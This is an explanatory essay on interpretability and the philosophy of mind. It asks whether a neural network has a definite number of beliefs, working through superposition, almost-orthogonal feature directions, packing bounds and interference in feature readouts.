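# Near-orthogonal features, interference, and whether a neural network has a definite number of beliefs

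## What would count as one belief in a neural network?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of steps. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, take in text and predict how it continues. A training procedure adjusts billions of internal settings, called weights, until the predictions are good. Because nobody writes these settings by hand, researchers have to investigate what the network has learned. Those who work in mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains networks by their internal mechanisms, can work out much of this from the lists of numbers. Some of them, and some philosophers, describe what they find there as the network's beliefs. If that description is apt, it should make sense to ask how many beliefs a network has at a given moment. According to one argument, which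 starts from how networks pack information together, this question has no definite answer.

### Layers, activation vectors and features

Each step in the series is a layer. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes a network as a cascade of linear operations, which multiply the incoming numbers by weights and add up the results, and non-linear ones, such as replacing every negative number with zero. In a language model, each layer produces a list of numbers, called the activation vector, for each position in the text (a word or piece of a word). A vector of n numbers specifies a point in an n-dimensional space, called the activation space, just as two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper.

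A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the property of being in French. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, worked with the idea that each feature has its own direction in activation space. When the text is in French, the network adds some amount of the French direction to the activation vector. The whole vector is then a sum:

$$a = c_1 d_1 + c_2 d_2 + \dots + c_N d_N$$

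Here a is the activation vector, N is the number of features the network can represent, each d is a feature direction (an arrow of length one), and each c is a coefficient, the amount of that direction in the sum. An absent feature has a coefficient of zero, and k is the number of features active at once, meaning those with nonzero coefficients.

Suppose that, in a three-dimensional activation space, the direction for "in French" is (1, 0, 0) and the direction for "contains a question" is (0, 0.6, 0.8). If the first feature has a coefficient of 2 and the second a coefficient of 0.5, the activation vector is (2, 0.3, 0.4), and k is 2. The small model network in *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) has the same form, but one random draw determines whether each feature is active and another determines how strongly. The number of active features is therefore definite by construction, however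 much their strengths vary, whereas a trained network may not have a definite number.

In three dimensions, at most three directions can be at right angles to one another. Elhage and colleagues called the strategy of storing more features than there are dimensions "superposition", and it forces the directions to overlap. Treating each feature as a single direction is also somewhat idealised. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* notes that some features have a more complicated geometry.

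### Vehicles, contents and tokenings

Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" in two ways, and the difference matters when counting features. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, collects examples from well-known papers, in which features are described in one sentence as parts of the network connected by weights and in another as things the network detects in a picture, such as a cat's whiskers. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend a distinction long used by philosophers of mind between the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal item that does the representing, and its content, which is what that item represents. On a street map, the printed lines are the vehicles and the layout of the streets is the content. A feature in the sense of a property of the input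 is a content, while a feature direction is a vehicle.

The direction alone is not quite the vehicle either, because a network has its French direction for as long as its weights stay the same, even when it is processing Finnish text or not running at all. Only the activity along that direction comes and goes. Philosophers call the occurrence of a vehicle at a time a tokening (unrelated to the "tokens" into which engineers cut text). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates this with a spreadsheet. When someone types a 4 in cell A1, the computer tokens a sentence of machine language that means "numerical value 4 in cell A1". If column B is set to double column A, the computer then tokens a sentence that puts an 8 in B1. These tokenings are easy to count because a sentence of machine language is either present or absent.

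Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that language models carry some content in directions and some in the distances between activation vectors, which components called attention heads compute. If so, a count of active features would leave out the content carried by distances.

### From representation to belief

Calling any of this a belief requires a theory of belief. One is representationalism, whose core ideas most contemporary philosophers of mind accept, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) define believing that P as having an internal representation, or vehicle, with P as its content and the appropriate causal powers. For it to have those powers, according to the encyclopedia, the representation must be ready for use in relevant inferences and in working out how to get what one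 wants. Jerry Fodor, the view's best-known defender, also required that everyday generalisations about belief and desire be largely true of such states. One such generalisation is that someone who wants a thing and believes an action will bring it about tends to take that action. Rival theories define belief by patterns of behaviour and don't require vehicles, so on those theories there may be nothing inside the network to count.

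A network can represent something without believing it. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) proposes that an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature in a form the system can use, if using that information enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and if the state is part of the mechanism behind that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about both the streets and the ink the printer had in stock, but it represents only the streets to a driver who navigates by it. For belief, Yetman points to the stricter standards of the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein, who require accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use appropriate to a belief. According to Williams and colleagues, Herrmann and Levinstein think a state can meet these standards to a greater or lesser degree. On this view, a network may have no exact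 number of beliefs even if its feature directions don't overlap.

People also believe many things they are not thinking about. The encyclopedia's example is Harry, who finds plaid ties hideous. His belief is occurrent on the rare occasions when it comes to mind and stored the rest of the time. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) applies this distinction to neural networks, with activations encoding occurrent attitudes and weights encoding stored ones.

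Stored beliefs are nearly impossible to count. Anyone who believes that there are eight planets presumably also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. Even if only the first belief has its own representation and the others count as beliefs because they follow quickly from it, quickness is a matter of degree, so it is unclear where these derived beliefs end. Occurrent beliefs avoid most of this trouble. On the representationalist view, a proposition that the network could derive but has not derived is not represented in the activation vector, so it does not add to the count.

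### What a count has to assume

Counting active features gives the number of occurrent beliefs only if the features represent whole propositions, which can be true or false. Many reported features look more like concepts, such as Rwanda, sadness, and the Golden Gate Bridge. Chalmers shows why concepts are not enough. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". He allows that some features may be propositional, and mentions one that seems to encode that a piece of code is unsafe. "This text is in French" would be a similar case, in which the text supplies the subject and the feature supplies the predicate. By the same reasoning, however, the bridge feature represents "this passage mentions the Golden Gate Bridge", and every feature represents a proposition about the text. That reading is not absurd, but it makes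 the requirement for having a belief very weak.

There are too many other propositions for each to have its own feature, so the network must build them from parts. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues, who used probes (small classifiers trained on activation vectors) to recover facts such as that Greg lives in Italy. The vectors for the name and the country share values in a special region of activation space, which binds them into one proposition. If a text places Greg in Italy and Ana in Peru, the network represents two propositions using four active concepts, and counting the concepts doesn't show which person lives in which country. Counting features therefore gives, at most, the number of the simplest beliefs.

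The feature must also play the role of a belief, since a system can represent the same proposition as a goal or as a mere supposition. The best evidence that it does comes from interventions. In an experiment that Chalmers recounts, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and found that its activation vectors encoded the state of the board. When they changed the pattern for a black tile on square e4 to the pattern for a white one, the network made moves that suited a white tile. The network was using the vector as a record of the board, which is much of what a belief does. The test is less decisive for the French feature. If someone added the French direction in the middle of an English letter and the model went on in French, that would fit a goal of writing French about as well as a belief that the text is in French.

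Even if all this is granted, the number of beliefs still depends on what one counts. Suppose a model with forty layers reads a French letter 500 positions long, and the feature "this text is in French" is active at every layer and position. The feature is then present in forty activation vectors at each position and 20,000 over the whole letter. Someone who counts contents will say that the network has one belief, while someone who counts tokenings, the individual occurrences of that content, will say forty or 20,000. Since the layers run one after another, a third person might see a single vehicle that persists from layer to layer, as a sentence stays on a blackboard through a lesson. Ordinary usage does not settle which count is right because, according to the encyclopedia, people use "belief" for the proposition represented, for the particular stored token of it, and for the state of having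 it stored. The network's structure does not obviously settle it either. Williams and colleagues argue that a complex system has no single correct division into parts, and that one division is better than another only for some purpose.

Counting at only one layer and one position removes this ambiguity. Each feature direction then occurs at most once, so counting distinct contents gives the same result as counting their occurrences, provided that no two directions share a content. The ambiguity is real but shallow, like asking how many words a page contains without saying whether repeats count.

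The stipulation matches the common practice of training a sparse auto-encoder, a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation vector as a long list in which nearly all the entries are zero. By Chalmers's account, a 2024 study applied one to a middle layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The longest list had 34 million entries (N), of which about 100 (k) were active at a time, while the activation vector had somewhere over 10,000 numbers (n), though the exact figure is proprietary. The value of k looks like it could serve as a count of beliefs, but just under half of the entries seemed interpretable, and Claude itself did the interpreting.

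### Why anyone would want the number

The practical interest lies in knowing what a system takes to be true. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the example of a drone that delivers pizza. Its goal is friendly, but if its map marks a highway as the destination, it will set the pizza down in traffic. Chalmers calls the project of finding such states propositional interpretability: the interpretation of a system in terms of its attitudes, such as belief and desire, to propositions. His central challenge for the field is thought logging, which means building a second system that takes the computational facts about an AI system and writes down its attitudes as they come and go. In his miniature example, a chess program's log has a line for the goal of winning, a line for the judgment, with a credence of 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then lines for the goal of making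 that move and for the move itself. (The 0.8 measures how confident the program is. It does not say that the judgment is only four-fifths present.)

Chalmers recognizes that a full log might be infinitely long, for much the same reason as in the planets case, because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. He suggests logging only the occurrent attitudes, or only the most significant ones. A first step would be to run a sparse auto-encoder at every position and record which features are active. Each line in such a log presupposes that something is present, and the number of lines for a given moment is the count of what is present then. A log can be useful without being exact, since missing one faint judgment about the weather does little harm. But if two logs of different lengths could be equally correct, the question of whether a log is complete would have no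 answer.

According to the argument from interference, a neural network has no definite number of beliefs. When a network stores more features than it has dimensions, their directions overlap, so the readout along one direction (the value that comes from measuring the activation vector along it) includes interference, a contribution from other active features. Readouts along belief-carrying directions therefore vary gradually from zero to clearly active, and no particular value marks the point at which a belief's vehicle is tokened. This leaves some beliefs neither clearly present nor clearly absent. If it is vague which beliefs are present, then no fact settles how many there are.

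## How many almost-orthogonal directions fit in a space?

The argument from interference depends on overlapping feature directions, so it matters how much the directions must overlap for a network to store a given number of features. The usual measure of overlap is the cosine of the angle between two directions. For arrows of length one, the cosine equals the dot product, which is found by multiplying the corresponding coordinates and adding the results. In a plane, for example, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6. The cosine is 1 for identical directions, −1 for opposite directions, and 0 for directions at right angles, which are called orthogonal.

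A space of n dimensions can contain exactly n mutually orthogonal directions. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (Svozil, 2025) gives the standard proof. Suppose a weighted sum of mutually orthogonal directions is zero. Taking the dot product of the sum with any one of those directions removes every other term, so that direction's weight must be zero. No direction is therefore a combination of the others, and an n-dimensional space cannot contain more than n such directions. The activation vectors of Mistral 7B, a small language model, have 4,096 numbers (Luisto, 2025, *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*), so the model can store at most 4,096 features per layer if no feature may interfere with any other. This limit applies only if the cosine between every pair of features must be exactly zero.

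### Why random directions are nearly orthogonal

Take one fixed direction and pick another at random, with no part of the space favoured. Because the choice of axes is arbitrary, the fixed direction may as well be the first axis, (1, 0, ..., 0). The cosine between the two is then simply the first number in the random vector. The squares of that vector's n numbers add up to 1, since its length is one, and by symmetry they all have the same average. The average squared cosine is therefore 1/n, and the typical size of the cosine (the square root of that average) is

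$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The root-mean-square cosine between two random directions in a plane is 0.71, so they typically overlap heavily. In 4,096 dimensions it is 1/64, or about 0.016, so a typical pair is within one degree of a right angle.

With thousands of directions there are millions of pairs, and some will overlap much more than the typical pair does. To bound how often this happens, *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* (2026) uses an even simpler kind of random direction, in which a coin toss makes each number either +1/√n or −1/√n. The cosine of two such directions is a sum of n terms, each equally likely to be +1/n or −1/n. It behaves like the difference between heads and tails in n tosses, divided by n. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, then limits the probability that the cosine exceeds a chosen tolerance ε in either direction:

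$$P(|\cos| > \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$$

For n = 4,096 and ε = 0.1, heads and tails would have to differ by at least 410 in 4,096 tosses. The chance of that is below one in 390 million.

### From one pair to a whole set

Now draw N directions in this way. They form N(N−1)/2 pairs, and the probability that at least one pair breaks the tolerance is at most the sum of the probabilities for the separate pairs. This step, the union bound, needs no assumption that the pairs are independent. It gives

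$$P(\text{some pair fails}) \le \frac{N(N-1)}{2} \cdot 2e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2} < N^2 e^{-n\varepsilon^2/2}$$

The right-hand side is no greater than 1 as long as

$$N \le e^{n\varepsilon^2/4}$$

Up to that size, the probability of failure is less than 1, so at least one draw must give N directions with every cosine within ε of zero. The proof doesn't identify which draw succeeds, but nearly all draws succeed when N is somewhat smaller. At a tenth of the maximum N, the chance of failure is below 1 percent.

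For 4,096 dimensions the formula gives these numbers:

| Tolerance ε | Permitted angles | Directions guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 87.1° to 92.9° | 12 |
| 0.1 | 84.3° to 95.7° | about 28,000 |
| 0.2 | 78.5° to 101.5° | about 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| 0.3 | 72.5° to 107.5° | about 10⁴⁰ |

The formula gives a number of directions that is guaranteed to fit, which may be far below the largest number that fits. This is why the first row shows fewer than 4,096, even though 4,096 orthogonal directions satisfy any tolerance. In 4,096 dimensions, the formula improves on the orthogonal set only when ε exceeds about 0.09.

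According to *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018), the mathematicians Kainen and Kůrková discovered exponentially large sets of this kind in 1993. *On Graphical Models and Convex Geometry* (2021) reports a later bound of theirs, exp(nε²/2), which guarantees about 780 million directions at ε = 0.1 instead of 28,000. Roughly, the improvement comes from choosing the directions one at a time instead of drawing the whole set at random, where a single pair too far from orthogonal makes the set fail. Each chosen direction rules out only a tiny share of the space for the next one, so the process can continue until the excluded shares cover the whole space.

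Nobody knows the true maximum. Luisto explains that finding it is a version of the sphere-packing problem, which mathematicians have solved in only a few dimensions. He also calculates an upper limit from the area each direction takes up on the surface of a sphere. For 4,096 dimensions and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 7 × 10⁷¹¹, but he considers such limits useless in practice because the same method allows about 10⁶¹⁸ exactly orthogonal directions, when the correct number is 4,096. In 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, his simulations suggest that between a thousand and a hundred thousand directions are achievable, while the union bound guarantees only six.

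### No count without a tolerance

The number of features that fit in 4,096 dimensions therefore depends on the tolerance chosen for overlap. If no overlap is allowed, the number is 4,096. Raising the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the guaranteed number by about twenty trillion, because the exponent depends on the square of the tolerance. The geometry doesn't determine which tolerance to use. As Svozil points out, the overlap a network can tolerate depends on which features are active together and how strongly, how later steps read them, and how much error the task allows.

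This gives less support to the argument for indeterminate beliefs than it might seem to. Once n and ε are fixed, the maximum number of almost-orthogonal directions is definite, although unknown. A trained network's weights also determine its directions. Choosing a stricter tolerance changes how many of them a researcher would call almost orthogonal, but not the directions themselves.

### The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma

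For the claim that exponentially many almost-orthogonal directions fit, *Toy Models of Superposition* refers readers to the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma. This is a theorem about compressing a set of points. In the form that Luisto uses, a linear map can carry m points from a space of any dimension into n dimensions, changing the squared distance between any two of them by at most a fraction δ, as long as

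$$n > \frac{8 \ln m}{\delta^2}$$

The constant 8 varies between published proofs. The number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. In Luisto's example, ten thousand images of a million pixels each need only about 7,000 dimensions for δ = 0.1.

We can apply the lemma to feature directions by starting with N features in an N-dimensional space, each represented by an arrow along its own axis. The points to map are the tips of these arrows and the origin. The distances from the origin give the arrows' lengths, and the lengths together with the distances between tips determine the angles. A map that nearly preserves all these distances must therefore nearly preserve the right angles between the arrows, and Svozil shows that no cosine ends up larger than 2δ/(1−δ). For a fixed δ, the N that the lemma permits grows exponentially with n. This is a good picture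 of superposition, in which a space with an axis for every feature is compressed into a smaller one.

The lemma gives poor estimates for real models, however. By Luisto's calculation, at a tolerance of 0.1, it guarantees more than the n orthogonal directions an n-dimensional space already has only when n reaches nearly 30,000. In 4,096 dimensions it guarantees no more than three. The guarantee is so weak because the lemma preserves distances within any set of points, while a packing needs only one favourable set. Svozil treats the lemma and the random draw as two views of the same high-dimensional fact, so multiplying their exponential factors together would be a mistake.

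### Some overlap is unavoidable

All these results say how many directions can fit within a tolerance. The Welch bound runs the other way and gives a minimum overlap for a given number of directions. When N is greater than n, the largest cosine in the set, ignoring its sign, is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n(N-1)}}$$

The proof starts from an N-by-N table of the cosines between all the directions. Each direction has a cosine of 1 with itself, so the diagonal adds up to N. The table's eigenvalues, which measure how much it stretches space along its principal axes when used as a linear map, also add up to N. At most n of them are nonzero, because the directions lie in n dimensions. The squared entries of the table have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues. That sum is smallest when n eigenvalues each equal N/n, so it is at least N²/n. Subtracting the N ones on the diagonal leaves at least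 N²/n − N for the other N(N−1) squared entries. The largest of these is at least their average, which gives the formula.

Among 4,097 directions in 4,096 dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by 1/4,096 or more. For 28,000 directions, that minimum rises to about 0.014. The formula never exceeds 1/√n, which *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) gives as its approximate value when the number of directions N is much larger than the number of dimensions n. In 4,096 dimensions this limit is 1/64, which is also the typical overlap of two random directions.

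*Two are better than one* (2011) notes that no arrangement can attain the Welch bound once N exceeds the square of the dimension, which is about 17 million for a width of 4,096, so the real minimum is higher for such large sets. The paper also derives a stronger lower bound on their worst cosine. If the number of directions quadruples with every added dimension, that bound approaches 0.71, the cosine of 45 degrees, as the dimension grows. The number of directions can therefore grow exponentially while the worst cosine stays small only if the growth rate is slow.

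Further training therefore can't remove all overlap from a network that stores more features than it has dimensions. The bound doesn't specify which pairs overlap, though. Two features that never need to be read at the same time, such as "this text is in French" and "this text is in Finnish", might overlap without much harm to the network's performance.

### Feature capacity

The Welch bound concerns the worst pair, whereas Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how the features share out the space. They define the capacity of a feature as the fraction of a dimension that it receives. When all directions have length one, as they do here, the capacity of feature i is

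$$C_i = \frac{1}{\sum_{j}(d_i \cdot d_j)^2}$$

The sum runs over all N features, including feature i itself, which contributes 1. A feature orthogonal to all the others has a capacity of 1, and each overlap lowers it. The general formula also allows for arrows of different lengths, and gives a capacity of 0 to a feature the network does not represent. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the capacities add up to at most n.

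In an antipodal pair, two features point in opposite directions. The cosine between them is −1, so each has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a triangle, three features lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The cosine between any two is −1/2, so each has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

| Arrangement | Dimensions | Features | Capacity of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
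| Triangle | 2 | 3 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Pentagon | 2 | 5 | 2/5 | 2 |
| Tetrahedron | 3 | 4 | 3/4 | 3 |

Each of these arrangements uses up its dimensions. The triangle also attains the Welch bound, which is 1/2 for three directions in a plane. The pentagon can't attain its bound of 0.61, because it has five directions, more than the square of its two dimensions. Its worst pairs have a cosine of −0.81, which is well above the bound in magnitude.

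These shapes also appear in training. When Elhage and colleagues trained a small network with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the features' capacities (which they called dimensionalities) clustered at such fractions, though they suspected that this regularity was partly specific to their toy model. Scherlis and colleagues studied a different toy model, in which the best arrangement gives each of the most important features a whole dimension, lets moderately important features share dimensions, and leaves out the least important.

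The limit on total capacity doesn't limit the number of features, because the shares can be arbitrarily small. If a network stored 28,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, their average capacity would be at most about a seventh. Capacity depends only on the features' directions and stays the same whether or not a feature is active, so a capacity of a seventh doesn't mean that a belief is one-seventh present. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that capacity is a geometric statistic, which by itself shows neither how accurately the feature can be recovered nor whether the network uses it.

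### What could be represented and what is active now

Svozil distinguishes the dimension of the space (n), the size of the repertoire (N), and the number of features active at once (k). The packing results so far show how large N could be for a given n, regardless of what the network is doing. The number of occurrent beliefs, meaning those active at a given moment, depends on k. A network with room for 6 × 10¹⁷ features does not have that many beliefs active at once, just as a speaker with a vocabulary of 40,000 words does not say them all at once.

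A large repertoire still affects the count indirectly, because it determines how many combinations of features need distinct activation vectors. With 28,000 directions there are about 390 million pairs, and the tolerance limits the cosine of each. But an activation vector is a sum over all the active features, and there are more than 10²⁸⁶ ways to choose a hundred active features from 28,000, even before counting different coefficients. Limiting the pairwise cosines doesn't guarantee that all these sums differ.

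Shi and colleagues give a simple example of two combinations of features that produce the same activation vector. If all three features in the triangle are active with the same coefficient, their arrows cancel and the activation vector is zero, as it is when no feature is active. No procedure that uses only the vector can distinguish these two cases.

Features can cancel completely even when their overlaps are smaller than the triangle's. Eleven directions can be arranged in a ten-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional space so that every pair has a cosine of −0.1, which is within the tolerance of 0.1. If all eleven features are equally active, their sum is zero. Its squared length, in units of the squared coefficient, is 11 from the directions themselves minus 110 × 0.1 from the overlaps.

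An exact cancellation like this requires a special arrangement of directions and the right features active together. Choosing the directions well can rule it out when few features are active. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a layer can store exponentially many features even if the next step must read each one with a linear operation. There is a separate limit on how many features can be active at once before the reading fails, which depends on both the decoder and the directions.

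## Why does one active feature make others look slightly active?

A feature's readout is the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction. The two directions used earlier, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), have a cosine of 0.6. If only the first feature is active, with a coefficient of 2, the activation vector is (2, 0). The first readout is 2, which is correct, but the second is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, even though the second feature is absent. The second readout is nonzero because a dot product measures how far a vector extends along a direction, regardless of which feature produced the vector.

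### Signal, interference and residual

Shi and colleagues split a readout of this kind into three terms. Let e stand for whatever part of the activation vector the N features do not account for, so that the vector is the sum of the weighted feature directions plus e. The readout of feature i is then

$$d_i \cdot a = \underbrace{c_i}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} (d_i \cdot d_j)\, c_j}_{\text{interference}} + \underbrace{d_i \cdot e}_{\text{residual}}$$

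The signal is feature i's own coefficient, because a direction of length one has a dot product of 1 with itself. The interference has a term for every other feature, equal to that feature's coefficient times its cosine with feature i. Features that are absent or orthogonal to feature i contribute nothing. The terms can be positive or negative, so interference can raise the readout of an absent feature above zero or hide a feature that is present.

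The residual is noise plus any structure in the vector that the list of features leaves out. If a researcher overlooks a feature, its contribution counts as part of the residual instead of the interference, but the readout stays the same.

Interference need not be random, although papers often model it as noise. It looks random only to someone who doesn't know the other features' coefficients. If the same text produces the same activation vector twice, the interference is the same both times.

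A later layer can also read a feature along a direction other than the feature's own. In the example above, the dot product with (0, 1.25) gives exactly the second coefficient, because (0, 1.25) is orthogonal to the first direction and has a dot product of 1 with the second. Both features can be read exactly this way because there are only two of them in two dimensions. When features outnumber dimensions, no set of reading directions can remove the interference from every readout for every combination of coefficients, because linear operations cannot recover N independent numbers from only n numbers.

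### Five features in a plane

The smallest instructive case is a regular pentagon, with five feature directions in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart. Neighbouring features have a cosine of 0.31, and features two steps apart have a cosine of −0.81. The table shows all five readouts for three combinations of active features, where every active feature has a coefficient of 1 and there is no residual.

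| Active features | Readout 1 | Readout 2 | Readout 3 | Readout 4 | Readout 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.5 | −1.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

In the first row, one active feature gives all four absent features a nonzero readout. In the second row, Levine's illustration of superposition, the two active neighbours each add 0.31 to the other's readout. Levine calls this excess modest, and tolerable as long as few features are active at once.

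The interference is worse in the third row. Features 1 and 3 are present, but each has a reading of only 0.19, while feature 2 is absent and has a reading of 0.62. The directions of features 1 and 3 sum to a vector of length 0.62 that points exactly along direction 2, so the activation vector is the same as if feature 2 were active alone with a coefficient of 0.62.

No other arrangement of the five features would reduce the total overlap. Each feature's squared cosines with the other four add up to 1.5, so the total for the pentagon is 7.5. This equals the minimum from the proof of the Welch bound, N²/n − N, for five directions in a plane.

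### Training small networks to share dimensions

Training also produced the pentagon in an experiment from *Toy Models of Superposition*. Elhage and colleagues built networks small enough to draw and trained them to compress N features into fewer than N dimensions and then recover them. They used synthetic data because nobody has a complete list of the features in real text. Each input was a list of N coefficients, each of which was zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1.

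The network adds up arrows weighted by these coefficients to get an activation vector a, and then estimates each coefficient from it:

$$\hat{c}_i = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot a + b_i)$$

Here w is the feature's arrow, whose length training can change, and b is an adjustable constant called the bias. ReLU is the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the arrows and biases to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

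$$L = \sum_i I_i\,(c_i - \hat{c}_i)^2$$

The importance I sets how much an error on feature i counts. If a feature's arrow shrinks to zero, the network no longer represents that feature.

When the network had two dimensions for five features of varying importance, the number of features it kept depended on their sparsity. When the features were dense, with nearly all active on every input, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80 percent sparsity, it kept the four most important features, arranged in two antipodal pairs, and dropped the fifth. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

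Sparsity matters because the worst errors occur when several features are active together. At 80 percent sparsity, about 26 percent of inputs have two or more of the five features active, compared with about 8 percent at 90 percent sparsity.

Shi and colleagues calculate the trade-off exactly in a simpler case. Two equally important features must share one dimension, and each is independently active, with a coefficient of 1, with probability p. If the network stores only one feature, it makes a squared error of 1 whenever the other is active, so its average loss is p. If it stores them as an antipodal pair, a single active feature gives readouts of 1 and −1, which ReLU turns into the correct values of 1 and 0. The pair fails only when both features are active, because they cancel and both readouts are 0. The squared error is then 2, so the average loss is 2p². At p = 0.2, the average loss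 is 0.08 for the pair and 0.2 for storing one feature. The pair has the lower loss as long as p is below one half.

The ReLU is essential here because it makes negative interference harmless to an absent feature. When Elhage and colleagues trained a version without it, that version kept only as many features as it had dimensions, however sparse the features were. The two antipodal pairs also lie on perpendicular lines, so a feature in one pair adds nothing to the readouts in the other. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) generalises this by dividing activation space into subspaces, where features interfere only if they share a subspace.

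A pentagon also has positive interference of 0.31 between neighbours, which the ReLU does not remove. The trained network reduced it with a slightly negative bias, which pushes small positive readouts below zero, and its arrows changed length to compensate. The drawback is that a negative bias can also remove the readouts of weakly active features. A bias large enough to remove the full 0.31 would set the output to zero for any feature active alone with a coefficient below 0.31.

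*Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a small network that handles 100 features, each active 2 percent of the time. Because features share neurons, an active feature raises the outputs of inactive ones above zero. Training reduced this interference by shrinking every response, so an active feature produced only about 0.81 of the output it should have.

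### What the toy result supports

The toy-model experiment, published in September 2022, showed that ordinary training can produce superposition when the data are sparse. Its networks had at most a few hundred features. Several groups, including researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, reproduced parts of it. Redwood also found that the sparsity at which features begin to share dimensions depends heavily on the choice of non-linear operation.

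Training in two dimensions often got stuck, so Elhage and colleagues fitted each model several times and kept the one with the lowest loss. The pentagon is therefore the best solution they found, and a single run might well produce a different arrangement. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) later proved that regular polygons, including the pentagon, are critical points of the loss in two dimensions, meaning that a tiny change in the arrows or biases leaves the loss almost unchanged.

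A bigger limitation is that the data were made up. In the basic experiment each feature was active independently of the others, but in real text many features occur together. When Elhage and colleagues made some features occur together, training tended to give them orthogonal directions if there was room, and to place features that never occurred together opposite each other. Both arrangements put the overlap where it does the least harm. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) finds that interference can even be useful. If two features usually occur together and their directions overlap positively, each one raises the other's readout when the other is likely to be present. The harm from interference therefore depends on which features occur together as well as on the angles between their directions. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real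 networks.

### A million features, one hundred of them active

Random directions typically overlap much less in thousands of dimensions, as in a language model, than in two. Suppose there are 4,096 dimensions and a million random feature directions, and one feature is active with a coefficient of 1. Every other feature's readout then equals its cosine with the active feature, which is typically about 0.016 in magnitude. Almost none of these 999,999 readouts is exactly zero, so counting nonzero readouts would give about a million active features instead of one.

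Now let 100 features be active, each with a coefficient of 1, and let there be no residual. The readout of an absent feature is the sum of its cosines with the 100 active ones. Each cosine has a mean of zero and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1/n. The variances of independent terms add up, so the interference has a variance of k/n. Its standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is

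$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{100}{4096}} = \frac{10}{64} \approx 0.16$$

A hundred active features produce only ten times the interference of one, because many of the positive and negative terms cancel. The readout of an active feature is 1 plus the interference from the other 99, which is very slightly smaller than the interference on an inactive feature from all 100. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) also treats interference on active and inactive features separately.

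The figure of 0.156 agrees with *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017), which gives the signal-to-noise ratio for a sum of k random vectors as √(n/k). That ratio is 6.4 here, the reciprocal of 0.156. A residual of random noise with the same variance as ten active features would have the same effect as ten more of them, lowering the ratio to 6.1.

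Better directions would hardly help. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, the formula for the variance of interference includes the number of stored features. If every feature is stored and every active one has a coefficient of 1, it comes to

$$\frac{k}{n} \cdot \frac{N-n}{N-1}$$

With a million features, the second factor is 0.996, and the standard deviation is still 0.156. The factor approaches zero only when N is close to n, where there is almost no need to share dimensions.

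To count the features above a threshold, we need the shape of the distribution as well as its width. A sum of many small independent terms approximately follows the normal, bell-shaped curve. Researchers in hyperdimensional computing, which calculates with long random vectors, have justified the same approximation in this way, according to *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing* (2020). A threshold of 0.3 lies 1.92 standard deviations above zero, and about 2.74 percent of a normal distribution lies beyond that point. Of the 999,900 absent features, about 27,400 therefore read above 0.3. Essentially all of the 100 active ones do too, which gives a total of about 27,500. The same calculation for other thresholds gives these averages:

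| Threshold | Absent features above it | Active features above it | Total counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 27,400 | 100 | about 27,500 |
| 0.5 | about 690 | 100 | about 790 |
| 0.7 | about 4 | about 97 | about 101 |
| 0.8 | fewer than 1 | about 90 | about 90 |

Moving the threshold from 0.3 to 0.8 divides the count by about 300. Yet exactly 100 features in this example have a coefficient of 1, and the other 999,900 have a coefficient of 0. Intermediate values occur only in the readouts, so no feature is a borderline case of being active.

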